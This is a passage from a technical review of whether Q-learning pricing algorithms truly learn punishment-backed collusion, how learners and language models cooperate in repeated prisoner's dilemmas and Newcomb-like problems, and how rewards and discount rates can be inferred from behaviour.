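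den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, made the general objection that strategies which are not collusive can produce the same drop and return in prices. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, they concluded that a proper test has to check every deviation by one seller, and did this exhaustively for a market with two prices.

### How much a best response earns

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers for two million periods each, with γ = 0.95. They first repeated the 2020 test and got much the same result. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. On average, it raised immediate profit by 0.035 and reduced later discounted profit by 0.208.

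They then calculated exact best responses to the same frozen policies. Switching to the best response would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average and 93.7 per cent at most. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were playing a best response, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

Undercutting the usual price is not enough to produce a gain of 17.5 per cent. If both sellers charge 1.78, each earns 0.323 per period, and a seller that undercuts the other once can earn at most 0.355 in that period. To gain 17.5 per cent, it would have to average about 0.38, which is possible only if its partner sometimes charges more than 1.78. The best response would therefore have to steer the partner into states where the partner's table contains a higher price.

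*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* reaches a similar conclusion without an exact calculation. It holds the competitors' strategies fixed while one algorithm keeps learning. That algorithm learns to exploit a collusive opponent through a deviation more complex than a single undercut.

### Why the 2020 study found much smaller losses

The 17.5 per cent figure seems inconsistent with the average on-path loss of 0.2 per cent that Calvano and colleagues reported. They concluded from their figure that even a very smart opponent would have little room to exploit the trained programs.

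Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two figures measure different things. As they read the 2020 procedure, its loss is what a seller could gain by changing one price in an on-path state and then following its own learned policy. In the two-shop example this loss is zero, because charging high is worth 30 and charging low once is worth 29.3. The exact best response can also change what the seller does later, and here it is the plan worth 31.05.

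The 2020 paper by Calvano and colleagues does not make clear whether they tested longer deviations or only one-step ones. They describe comparing each strategy with the best response to the rival's final strategy, which would cover longer plans. But they also describe finding the true values by solving linear equations. That fits a seller that deviates once and then returns to its own policy, because choosing the best price at every later step would make the equations non-linear. If they tested only one-step deviations, the half of sessions they counted as Nash equilibria passed a weaker test than Nash equilibrium requires.

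Small one-step losses can also add up. The loss that Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 averages 1.8 per cent over all states, including those that normal play never reaches. A plan that gained 1.8 per cent at every step would gain about 1.8/(1 − 0.95) = 36 per cent in total at γ = 0.95. So a gap of 17.5 per cent is compatible with their small losses.

The main 2026 experiment also stopped training after a fixed number of periods and restarted from random prices every 10,000 periods, whereas the original sellers trained without restarts until their policies were stable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule. The one-period cut was unprofitable in all five, and the best response gained 10.4 per cent on average. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that fuller training reduces the gain from the best response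 without eliminating it.

### Price rises and random policies

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also start price wars. This should not happen if the rival is retaliating for lost customers. Some of their algorithms settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punished deviations from them.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same reaction in 960 of their 1,024 pairs. When they forced one seller up to the monopoly price, the rival cut its own price, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, and prices then returned to their earlier level. This is odd for a cartel, since the rival gains customers when the other seller charges more. But it does not rule out deterrence because, as Epivent and Lambin acknowledge, an equilibrium strategy may respond to any departure from the usual prices, upward or downward.

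The return to high prices is also less informative than it looks. Two frozen policies without randomness always end up repeating some pattern of prices, because there are only 225 states. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every state led to the same pattern, so prices would return to it after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues found this in 92 per cent of their sessions and took it as evidence that the programs learn to restart cooperation.

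Pairs of random policies returned to their earlier prices in 70 per cent of trials, taking 14 periods on average. Trained pairs returned in 99 per cent of trials, taking about five periods. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, but random pairs usually return too, so a return alone is weak evidence that the policies learned to punish. It is not evidence against punishment either, because a strategy that punishes briefly and then forgives would also bring prices back from every state.

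### What happens with a new partner

When Calvano and colleagues gave trained sellers new rivals, they let the sellers keep learning. In 2022, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn ran the test with frozen policies in a version of the market with 20 prices. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarise it, sellers paired across training runs that differed only in their random numbers returned to competitive prices on average. But high prices survived a change of partner when each seller remembered only its own last price. Such a seller cannot react to a rival's price cut, so its high prices cannot depend on punishing one.

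Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 2,000 random pairings of their own frozen policies. The price-based collusion index fell from 0.669 with the original partners to 0.134 with new ones. The fall was just as large when both policies came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so disagreement about the target price does not explain it. Two policies seem to coordinate on high prices only if they learned together.

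Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired each seller with a scripted opponent that charges a high price until the seller undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. Play began with both prices high, and 77 per cent of sellers undercut the opponent within four periods. They conclude that the sellers have no working model of their opponent. That seems a little harsh, because a seller whose strategy is frozen sees only the last two prices and cannot learn that it faces a new opponent. It may also have rarely seen the starting prices in training.

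A table of this size could hold a punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand, one that punishes as long as the rival keeps its price low and one that punishes forever, and both worked as intended. The trained sellers could have learned such rules, but their tables look disordered outside the usual prices.

### High prices that rest on uncorrected estimates

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the trained pairs are in a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. Each player does what is best given its beliefs, which are correct about what actually happens. Its beliefs about what would happen otherwise may be wrong, but it never sees anything that would correct them. In a Nash equilibrium, each strategy must be a best response to what the others would really do. A Q-learning seller's beliefs are the estimates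 in its table.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, work out when this can happen. Suppose experimentation stops just after both sellers have charged a particular high price. They will charge it forever if two conditions hold in that state:

- Each seller's estimate for the high price is higher than its estimate for any other price.
- No estimate for another price is higher than the true value of charging the high price forever.

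Both conditions concern what the sellers have learned, and neither requires undercutting to be unprofitable. What happens after an undercut depends on the rest of the table. In the two-shop market with γ = 0.9, consider two tables that differ only in their estimates for other states:

| | Naive table: high | Naive table: low | Trigger table: high | Trigger table: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates after both charged high | 28 | 20 | 28 | 20 |
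| Estimates after any other prices | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

Two shops with the naive table charge high whatever happens, while two with the trigger table charge high until someone undercuts, then low forever. The observed prices are the same high prices in both markets. But a shop that always charged low would earn a discounted 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 against a naive rival and only 14 against a trigger rival, compared with 30 for staying high. The naive shops miss the large gain from undercutting because they estimate its value at 20 and never try it again.

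So Q-learning can in principle end in a real trigger strategy. Chica and colleagues prove that this strategy is then a best response from every state if γ is high enough (at least 0.5 for these shops). But they assume the required ranking of estimates and do not show how often training produces it. Calvano and colleagues never observed permanent punishment in their experiments.

Chica and colleagues prove that sellers who begin with every estimate at zero can lock in a high price if they happen to choose it throughout the experimentation phase. With two sellers and 15 prices, the proven lower limit on the probability of this is at most about 1 in 50,000. That limit is based on only one lucky path, so the real probability may be much higher. By the same argument, luck can also lock sellers into the competitive price if that price yields a profit.

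In the original experiment, random choices alone tested each price in each state about 20 times on average, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's claim that collusion survives because the sellers never try to deviate is too strong there. But most of those trials happened while the rival was also choosing at random, so the estimates partly reflect behaviour the rival has since abandoned. Chica and colleagues add that after long experimentation, a low estimate for undercutting may reflect punishment that the seller has experienced.

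Sellers' ignorance of untested states doesn't seem enough to explain the high prices either. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of prices from 15 to 200 without lengthening the training, far more states went untested, yet prices were lower, with the price-based index falling from 0.64 to 0.23. The sellers apparently need enough experience together to learn to return to a shared high price.

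### Evidence that the learned responses resemble punishment

Calvano and colleagues' best argument for punishment is the overshooting after small forced cuts, when the seller that had cut its price lowered it further in the next period. They point out that the rival's last price was still high, so the seller had no reason to go lower unless it anticipated the rival's reaction. They also found that, across learning settings, harsher reactions went with higher profits (a correlation of 0.76).

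This overshooting counts against the idea that prices simply drift back, but two frozen tables jump from one state to another, and each jump need not bring prices closer to their usual level. The consistent direction of the jumps is more persuasive evidence. In the session that Calvano and colleagues mapped in full, prices moved from all the other states towards low levels and then climbed. We wouldn't expect random tables to produce that pattern, so training probably did create a low-price phase, and each seller's table is adapted to it. The pattern doesn't show whether the phase reduces profit enough to deter the best deviation.

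In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) look for such a phase in the whole set of responses. They draw each pair of prices, or state, as a point, with an arrow to the pair that the frozen policies would choose next. In a small market with three prices, they compare all 101 Nash equilibria. In the collusive ones, many states lead back to the high price only through a low-price state. In a simple competitive equilibrium, every state leads straight to the competitive price.

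They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers with discount factors (γ) from 0.1 to 0.95. The size of the largest bottleneck correlated with a profit-based collusion index (0.67). The correlation was close to zero at γ = 0.1 (0.06) and strongest at γ = 0.95 (0.73). In a typical graph from the most collusive pairs at γ = 0.95, 223 of the 224 states other than the usual prices returned to those prices through a single bottleneck state, counting the bottleneck itself.

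This is good evidence that high profits go with an organised way back to high prices. It is weaker evidence of deterrence, because the measure leaves out prices and profits. Suppose both shops charge the high price if their prices matched in the last period, and the low price otherwise. Every disturbance then leads through a period of low prices, so the graph has a perfect bottleneck. If undercutting earns 5, a shop gains 2 at once and loses 2γ in the next period, so undercutting is profitable at any γ below 1. If undercutting earns 4, the shop gains 1 and loses 2γ, so the same strategies deter it whenever γ is above 0.5, although the graph is unchanged.

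Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose the graph as a screen to help regulators decide where to look, and warn that a bottleneck may be an arbitrary response in a state the sellers rarely met in training. The screen would also miss permanent punishment, because prices never return to the high level afterwards. When they formed 500 new pairs from policies trained in different runs at γ = 0.95, the profit-based index averaged 0.14, compared with 0.65 for the original pairs. They therefore agree with Lopes de Moraes and De Losso about the effect of new partners.

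Some learned policies sustain high profits against an opponent that plays a best response. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, trained 1,000 Q-learning policies and calculated a best response to each one. They called a policy "robust colluding" if it ranked in the top third for profit both with its training partner and against the best responder. They argue that even an opponent that optimises fully may do best by cooperating with these policies.

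This is compatible with the average gain of 17.5 per cent, because a policy can still earn a lot against an optimising opponent even when that opponent gains a lot by optimising. Luo and colleagues measure the policy's earnings, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measure the opponent's gain. The top third is also a relative standard, so a policy with that label need not earn any particular level of profit.

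Luo and colleagues then let sellers choose among types of policy and learning rates before meeting an unfamiliar rival for 10,000 periods. With equal costs of 1, the profit-based index was about 70 per cent in one equilibrium of this choice and about 50 per cent in another. When one seller had lower costs, collusion did not last. The researchers found no evidence of credible threats, meaning punishments that are worthwhile for the punisher to carry out. Firms can therefore sensibly choose software that leads to high prices even if its punishments are not optimal.

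### Disagreements about facts and about the word "punishment"

The studies agree that pairs of Q-learning sellers that train together usually learn high prices, that a forced price cut usually leads to a temporary fall in prices and is unprofitable, and that the arrangement breaks down with a new partner.

The dispute over how close the sellers are to a best response is factual. About half of the pairs are in equilibrium on the 2020 measure, but only one in 1,024 is on the exact measure. The exact calculation has so far covered only five pairs trained under the original rules, and running it on many more would settle most of the dispute. The experiments' relevance to real markets is also partly a factual question. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* accepts that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but says it does so only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's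 objective.

Whether trained pairs have learned to punish deviations depends on what counts as punishment. Most have learned a reaction that makes a simple price cut unprofitable, but almost none have learned one that makes every deviation unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the deterrence as incomplete, which seems the fairest description. Their title goes further than this, even though their own results show that 92 per cent of pairs deter the one-period cut.

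The stricter meaning is the right one for deciding whether a seller maximises discounted profit, because a maximiser cannot leave a more profitable plan unused. It may be less useful to a competition authority, since customers pay the high price whether the sellers have a good reason to keep it or have merely failed to find a better plan.

### What each test implies about maximising discounted profit

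The only direct test of whether a seller maximises discounted profit is to compare its strategy with the exact best response. The 6 per cent of sellers with nothing to gain do maximise it from their usual prices, given γ = 0.95 and that particular frozen partner. The others do not, however reasonable their reactions look, although a seller that misses a gain of 1 per cent is much closer to maximising profit than one that misses a gain of 17.5 per cent.

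If a forced price cut raises a seller's profit, the seller was not maximising. An unprofitable cut shows only that the learned policy beats that one alternative, so it cannot establish that the seller is maximising. A rival's reaction to a forced price rise does not show whether the rival is maximising until someone calculates what its other responses would have earned.

A pricing policy that fails against a new rival may still maximise profit against the rival it trained with, because a best response to one rival can be a poor response to another. The failure is, however, evidence against describing the policy as pursuing profit in markets generally. Random policies and strategy graphs help to identify what training has changed, but neither measures how much profit a seller has missed.

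Even an exact best response is best only against a partner whose strategy stays fixed. If the partner keeps learning, a plan that gains 17.5 per cent at first may lead to lower prices and profits later, and the calculation does not include that loss.

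## Interpreting learned play in repeated dilemmas and games with predictors

The pricing markets allow so many strategies that nobody can trace by hand why a pair of sellers settled where it did. The game between the two shops, which game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma, has only two actions, so we can follow the learning step by step. A player cooperates by charging the high price and defects by charging the low one. The payoffs are still 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

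### When cooperation can be an equilibrium

The shops' rule of permanent punishment has the name "grim trigger": cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. Against it, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

3/(1−γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1−γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1−γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ must be at least 0.5, the shops' break-even point. In general, the threshold is the gain from a lone defection (5 − 3) divided by the lone defector's payoff minus the payoff from mutual defection (5 − 1). The punishment is also credible, because neither player can gain by cooperating alone once both are defecting. No other rule sustains constant cooperation at a lower γ, because a player who always defects earns at least 1 per step whatever the other does, so no punishment can be harsher than permanent defection.

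If the game continues after each round with probability δ, then δ has the same effect as γ, as it did for the robot that someone might switch off. Players who value all rewards equally can therefore sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 0.5. If they also discount, γδ must be at least 0.5, so γ = 0.9 with δ = 0.5 is not enough.

If the players know how many rounds there will be, the argument for cooperating fails. Defecting earns more in the last round whatever the other player does. Nothing in the second-to-last round can then affect the last one, so defecting is better there too, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

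Reaching the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every γ, so a pair that defects at γ = 0.9 is consistent with the theory.

### How Q-learners come to cooperate

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a Q-learning program playing against a copy of itself. Both players choose from the same table of estimates and remember only the last round, so the table has eight entries, for four states with two actions each. The payoffs are those of Banchio and Mantegazza's investment game: 3.6 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 3.8 for the defector and 1.8 for the cooperator. In the main experiments, γ is 0.6.

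One policy this program can learn is "win-stay, lose-shift", also known as Pavlov. It cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round, and defects otherwise. A lone defection therefore leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again. The defector gains 0.2 at once and loses 1.6 in the next round, so Pavlov is an equilibrium if γ is at least 0.2/1.6 = 0.125.

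Suppose the program starts by always defecting and never explores. It reaches Pavlov in three phases:

1. Both players defect. The estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. If the estimate for cooperating in that state started above 5, it eventually becomes the higher of the two, and both players cooperate.
2. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation is still too high, so the players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. That estimate moves towards 6.5, its true value while they alternate. If the estimate for cooperating in the same state started above 6.5, both players eventually cooperate there too.
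3. They now cooperate in every round. The estimate for doing so rises towards 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9 if it started below 9, so nothing makes them switch again.

These conditions for learning concern the starting estimates, while the equilibrium condition depends only on γ and the payoffs. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection starts below 5, the same program in the same game defects forever. Both outcomes are equilibria at γ = 0.6.

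The same steps can produce cooperation that is not an equilibrium. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a lone defection against Pavlov gains 2 and then loses 2γ in the next round, so it increases the discounted total at every γ below 1. Yet at γ = 0.6 the three phases still lead to cooperation, with values of 2.5, 4.375 and 7.5 in place of 5, 6.5 and 9. The two copies share a table and never explore, so they always act alike and neither discovers what a lone defection would earn. A rival that always defected against the finished policy would earn 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, for a discounted total of 8.75, compared with 7.5 for cooperating.

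A designer who foresaw this might choose a different policy, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In Luo and colleagues' game, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate, whereas constant defection exploits Pavlov. When each side chooses a policy and a learning speed, the simulated payoffs have an equilibrium in which a tit-for-tat player that doesn't learn and a Pavlov player that keeps learning cooperate.

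Bertrand and colleagues extend their proof to programs that explore. If exploration is rare and the learning rate is low, the program reaches a cooperative policy with high probability, although that policy may be the alternating one from the second phase. They ran each combination of settings 100 times, and programs that explored 20 per cent of the time never learned to cooperate. A neural-network version trained first against random play and then against itself, and learned the Pavlov strategy after about 6,000 iterations.

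The proof depends on the shared table. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which players with separate tables keep changing strategy but play Pavlov most of the time. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) studies a different learning rule, Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis about the environment at random, according to its probability, and acts on it. If all the agents do this over a broad enough set of hypotheses, they come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. Agents that instead maximise expected reward over all their hypotheses may never learn to act optimally where one wrong action can cause a permanent loss, as a single defection does against grim trigger.

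### Language models and the chance of ending

Language models' training data includes discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so an experimenter has to separate a response to the incentives from a strategy learned from that data. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tried to do this by varying the chance that a match would end after each round. They told the models this chance, used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and stopped any match at 30 rounds.

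Each tournament began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Every player met every other, and successful ones then gained copies at the expense of the rest, for five phases in all. In the tournaments with the more advanced models, the cooperation rates were:

| Chance of ending | Chance of continuing | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) |
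|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini cooperated where grim trigger is an equilibrium and almost stopped where it is not. It grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16 in the last tournament, while GPT-4o mini died out after two phases. GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate rose to 96 per cent where grim trigger is not an equilibrium. This may mostly reflect a habit of opening with cooperation, because three quarters of all moves at that setting are first moves, when there is nothing yet to retaliate against.

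To make memorised strategies less useful, Payne and Alloui-Cros also included a random player, replaced it after each phase in one tournament, and ran another tournament dominated by language models. These controls are fairly weak, because the payoffs and the advice to defect when the game is likely to end are both standard in textbooks. They also ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed along with the chance that the game would end.

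*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tests more sharply whether models respond to the incentives or the wording. It repeats an experiment on people with six models, using payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of continuing is at least 35/65, or about 0.54. Two conditions described the same game in different words, one as a single round and the other as a game that would continue with probability 0.

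| Condition | People | Six models together | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 10% | 16% | 38% | 0% |
| Continues with probability 0 | 9% | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Continues with probability 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 100% | 2% |
| Continues with probability 0.75 | 38% | 38% | 99% | 1% |

People treated the two one-round games alike and cooperated more as further rounds became more likely. Taken together, the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned continuation, even at probability 0, but hardly responded to changes in the probability. Zheng and colleagues suggest that phrasing about the future triggers a general habit of cooperating. DeepSeek-R1 consistently defected, but constant defection is an equilibrium at any continuation probability, so its behaviour doesn't show whether it took the future into account.

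Two papers from 2026 also conflict. *CoopEval*, a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, found that the chance of a repeated game continuing made no difference to cooperation, as two earlier groups had found for the prisoner's dilemma. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* found that it did in a game where players decide whether to help others and pass on gossip about them. Most models, especially those built for reasoning, cooperated more as γ rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.99. Differences between the models and the games could explain the disagreement.

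Behaviour can also change while incentives stay fixed. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), seven models played with a stated chance, such as 99 per cent, that the game would continue. The paper's subtitle reports that expanded recall erodes cooperative intent. A player using grim trigger needs to remember only one round, so a longer record does not remove the cooperative equilibrium.

### Known endings and changes between model versions

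*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, mostly in games with a known length of ten rounds. The prompts used randomly chosen neutral letters, such as J and F, for the options to reduce the influence of familiar labels. Across ten games about cooperation, including four prisoner's dilemmas, the cooperation rate ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

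Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, when defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Affonso compares this with a theory in which players build a reputation and exploit it at the end.

A simpler calculation also fits Gemini's pattern. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting only in the last round earns 32, while cooperating throughout or defecting from round nine earns 30. Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed strategies, and this plan is a best response to tit-for-tat, which was one of them. Two players who both followed the plan would not be in equilibrium, because each could raise its total from 28 to 30 by defecting one round earlier.

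The clearest evidence that training influences play is the change between model versions. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 per cent to 57 per cent. The games stayed the same, so their incentives cannot explain these opposite shifts. Affonso attributes the shifts to differences in how companies train models after pretraining, but acknowledges that comparing finished models cannot identify the cause.

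The size of the gap between models is less certain. The nine frontier models completed one trial per combination of game and opponent. Only the other sixteen models also played each other, so the two groups' averages cover different opponents. Affonso planned tests with other cover stories and goals but did not run them at scale.

### When the environment predicts the policy

In all these games, the opponent responds to what a player has done. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study environments that respond to the policy itself, including the probabilities it gives to actions the agent doesn't take. In one of their examples, a self-driving car tries careful and aggressive driving on random days. Other drivers can't tell which day it is, and careful driving looks better. But once every such car drives carefully and other drivers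 know it, they cut in front of these cars more often.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or take both the closed box and an open one. A predictor has filled the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the open one. In Bell and colleagues' version, the open box contains 5 and the closed box contains 10 or nothing. If the agent's policy is to take the closed box alone with probability p, the predictor fills that box with probability p.

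| p | Average from taking one box | Average from taking both | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

At every p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But the policy's average payoff is 5 + 5p, which is highest when the policy always takes one box (p = 1).

A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it might take has the highest expected return of all available actions, given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, because under that policy taking both would earn 15 instead of 10. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy here, although it earns half as much as the best one.

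Q-learning and similar methods can settle only on ratifiable policies if they keep trying every action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. Once the policy settles, the predictor's behaviour settles too, and the estimates become accurate. If some action then had a higher return than one the policy still used, the learner would shift towards it, so the policy would not have settled. A learner that stops exploring can keep taking one box because it never finds out what taking both boxes would earn.

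Policy gradients can fail in the same way if the update treats the contents of the closed box as fixed. It then follows a slope of −5 in p, while the policy's true average reward has a slope of +5. The update omits the policy's effect on the predictor, much as standard training omits the effect of longer answers on the next reward model.

A one-round prisoner's dilemma between copies has a similar structure. If both cooperate with probability p, each earns 1 + 3p − p² on average, which is highest when both always cooperate. But whatever the value of p, defecting earns 1 + p more than cooperating, so only constant defection is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues point out that, in a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself.

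Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller's policy assigns to it. Avoiding Death is worth 10 and meeting Death is worth 0. If the policy favours Damascus, Aleppo has the higher expected return, and vice versa. The only ratifiable policy is an even mix, which is also the best policy, with an average return of 5. A learner that usually takes the action with the highest estimated return and rarely explores cannot mix evenly, so it keeps switching between the cities.

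Learners whose choice probabilities change smoothly with their value estimates can do better. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, they reliably learned to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time, provided their randomness faded slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which such learners move away from the only ratifiable policy whenever they come near it. So although the paper proves that every environment of this kind has a ratifiable policy if its responses change smoothly with the policy, a learner may be unable to reach it.

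### Whether learned play is evidence about rationality

Nobody programs a Q-learner with a theory of rational choice, so if it learns to cooperate or to take both boxes, we might treat its behaviour as independent evidence that doing so is rational. But the behaviour might instead mainly reflect the training process.

Newcomb's problem supports the training explanation. A Q-learner takes both boxes because it assigns values to actions while its policy stays roughly constant, and so does the predictor's behaviour. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies. These learners converge to the policy with the highest average payoff, so they take one box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds on Bell and colleagues' results with an agent that evaluates policies more directly. Philosophers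 disagree about whether a rational choice must be ratifiable, and these programs cannot settle the dispute because each one makes the comparison its designer built in.

The source of the reward can also matter. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer. If the overseer calculates the score from the expected utility of the agent's action, the overseer's decision theory may describe the agent's behaviour better than the agent's own.

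Settled behaviour is still somewhat informative, because a Q-learner that settles while exploring has found a policy whose actions are all best given that policy, and most policies don't meet this condition. The change in Gemini 2.5 Flash's play between continuation chances of 0.75 and 0.25 also agrees with rational choice theory, whatever caused the change. The theory therefore seems useful for predicting some learned behaviour, but such behaviour seems less useful for deciding what is rational.

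### What an experiment would need

To separate the explanations, an experimenter has to vary the incentives, the wording and the training independently. It would help to start with a fixed opponent whose rule the player knows, such as an announced grim trigger, because the theory then usually makes a single prediction. It often doesn't for two learners, since both cooperation and defection can be equilibria. If the continuation chance is 0.4 and the lone-defector payoff is 5, defecting against grim trigger is worth 5.67 and cooperating 5. Lowering that payoff to 4 reduces the value of defecting to 4.67, so a player who maximises points should switch to cooperating, while one who merely repeats familiar advice about the prisoner's dilemma has no reason to switch.

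Experimenters should then change the wording while keeping the payoffs and the chance of continuing fixed. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes such a design for a ten-round game. It varies the model's persona, the framing of the instructions and the format of the history, with 30 runs per condition. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses a similar set-up with four newer models. Zheng and colleagues' two descriptions of a single round suggest that some models would fail this test.

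Testing the effect of training requires several copies of one model that differ only in their random numbers, training rewards or learning method. Products from different companies differ in too many other ways for this comparison. If all the copies switch at the calculated threshold under every wording, the incentives explain their play, but if the copies play the same game differently, the training explains it. To study games with predictors, the experimenter could give Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus to learners that value actions and learners that value whole policies. The two kinds of learner should disagree in Newcomb's problem, because the best policy there isn't ratifiable. The best policy in Death in Damascus is ratifiable, so they should agree if both can mix evenly and their play settles.

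## Inferring a reward and a discount rate from behaviour

In the repeated games, the experimenters set the payoffs and checked whether the players maximised them. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists independently developed very similar methods. Economists mostly use them to predict how people would respond to a change such as a new tax, while machine-learning researchers want a reward for training a program. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off time, distance, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

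Recommending routes only requires a reward that predicts choices well. It is harder to find out what an agent wants or how patient it is, because very different rewards can explain the same choices.

### Three steps from choices to rewards

The procedure has three steps:

1. Assume a rule for how the agent chooses.
2. Assume a discount function, usually γ^t with a particular γ.
3. Search for rewards that would produce the observed choices under those assumptions.

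The choice rule depends on the value of each action a in each state s:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × expected value of the next state

The best-response assumption is that the agent always takes an action with the highest Q. The noisy-choice assumption is that better actions are only more likely:

probability of a in s = e^(Q(s,a)/σ) / (sum of e^(Q(s,b)/σ) over all available actions b)

Here σ measures the noise. With two actions, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities equals the difference in Q divided by σ. If one action's Q is higher by 1 and σ is 1, the agent takes that action 73 per cent of the time.

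Economists usually assume that the agent always takes its best action but that the observer can see only some of its reasons. Machine-learning researchers usually assume that the agent makes mistakes or values randomness for its own sake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that four leading methods from the two fields all search for rewards that maximise the probability of the observed choices under a formula of this kind.

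Assuming that the observed actions are best responses rules out very little, because if every reward is zero, every action is a best response. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method that addresses this by selecting small rewards that make the observed action better than the next-best one by as wide a margin as possible. The analyst chooses these criteria, so they are not evidence about the agent.

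### Impatience or a different taste

Suppose an agent takes outcome A now rather than outcome B one step later. It may be impatient, with rewards of 1 for A and 2 for B and a γ of 0.4, so that the delayed B is worth only 0.8. Or it may be patient, with rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B and a γ of 0.9. Only the impatient agent would choose B if both were available immediately.

How often the agent chooses A doesn't show whether it is patient or impatient. A is better by 0.2 for the impatient agent and by 1.1 for the patient one. If the noise level σ is 0.2 for the first and 1.1 for the second, both choose A 73 per cent of the time. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, notes more generally that multiplying all the rewards by a constant changes nothing observable if the noise grows in proportion.

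Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that fit a noisy policy in a single environment. Choose any γ below 1 and any value v for each state. Exactly one reward then fits:

r(s,a) = σ × log(probability of a in s) + v(s) − γ × expected v(next state)

The two rooms have four rewards, but the policy supplies only two independent probabilities, one per room, so v(A) and v(B) remain free even if we know γ and σ. If we set both to zero, each reward equals σ times the log probability of its action, and the agent appears to care only about the current step, however patient it really is. Pitis found something similar for optimal behaviour, which is consistent with any fixed γ below 1, given a suitable reward.

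### Reward shaping

Reward shaping changes rewards without changing which policies are best. Give each state a number Φ, called its potential, and replace the reward with

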